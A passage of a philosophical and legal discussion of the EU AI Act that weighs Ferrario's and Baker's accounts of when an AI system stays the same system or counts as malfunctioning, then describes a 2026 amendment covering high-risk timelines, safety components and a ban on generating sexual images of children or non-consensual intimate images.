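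The third condition makes it hard to describe a malfunction. If the tutor became much less accurate about dates, its level would fall, and by Ferrario's test the old tutor would no longer exist. We could say that the new one fails to meet the standards, but not that the old one has got worse. Ferrario ignores small fluctuations by grouping levels into broad bands, but a serious malfunction would push a system into a lower band. Baker's view is more natural here, since a hammer whose soft rubber head has worn away is still a hammer, though a malfunctioning one. The Act also avoids the problem, because a system that gives worse results doesn't count as new unless somebody has changed it.

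Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems on the market are the same. This matters when a school reports a fault in an AI tutor that other companies sell under different names, because the authorities have to decide whether the correction applies to those versions too.

Ferrario wrote before the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment left the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as those in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When someone else turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider now has to tell them about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider had clearly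 ruled out such a change.

Under the amended law, an AI system counts as a safety component of a product if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people, whatever its intended purpose. The second test is close to a causal-role account because it is based on what depends on the component.

The other case is a ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers break the ban if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. Those who deploy the system break the ban only if their purpose in using it is to produce such images.
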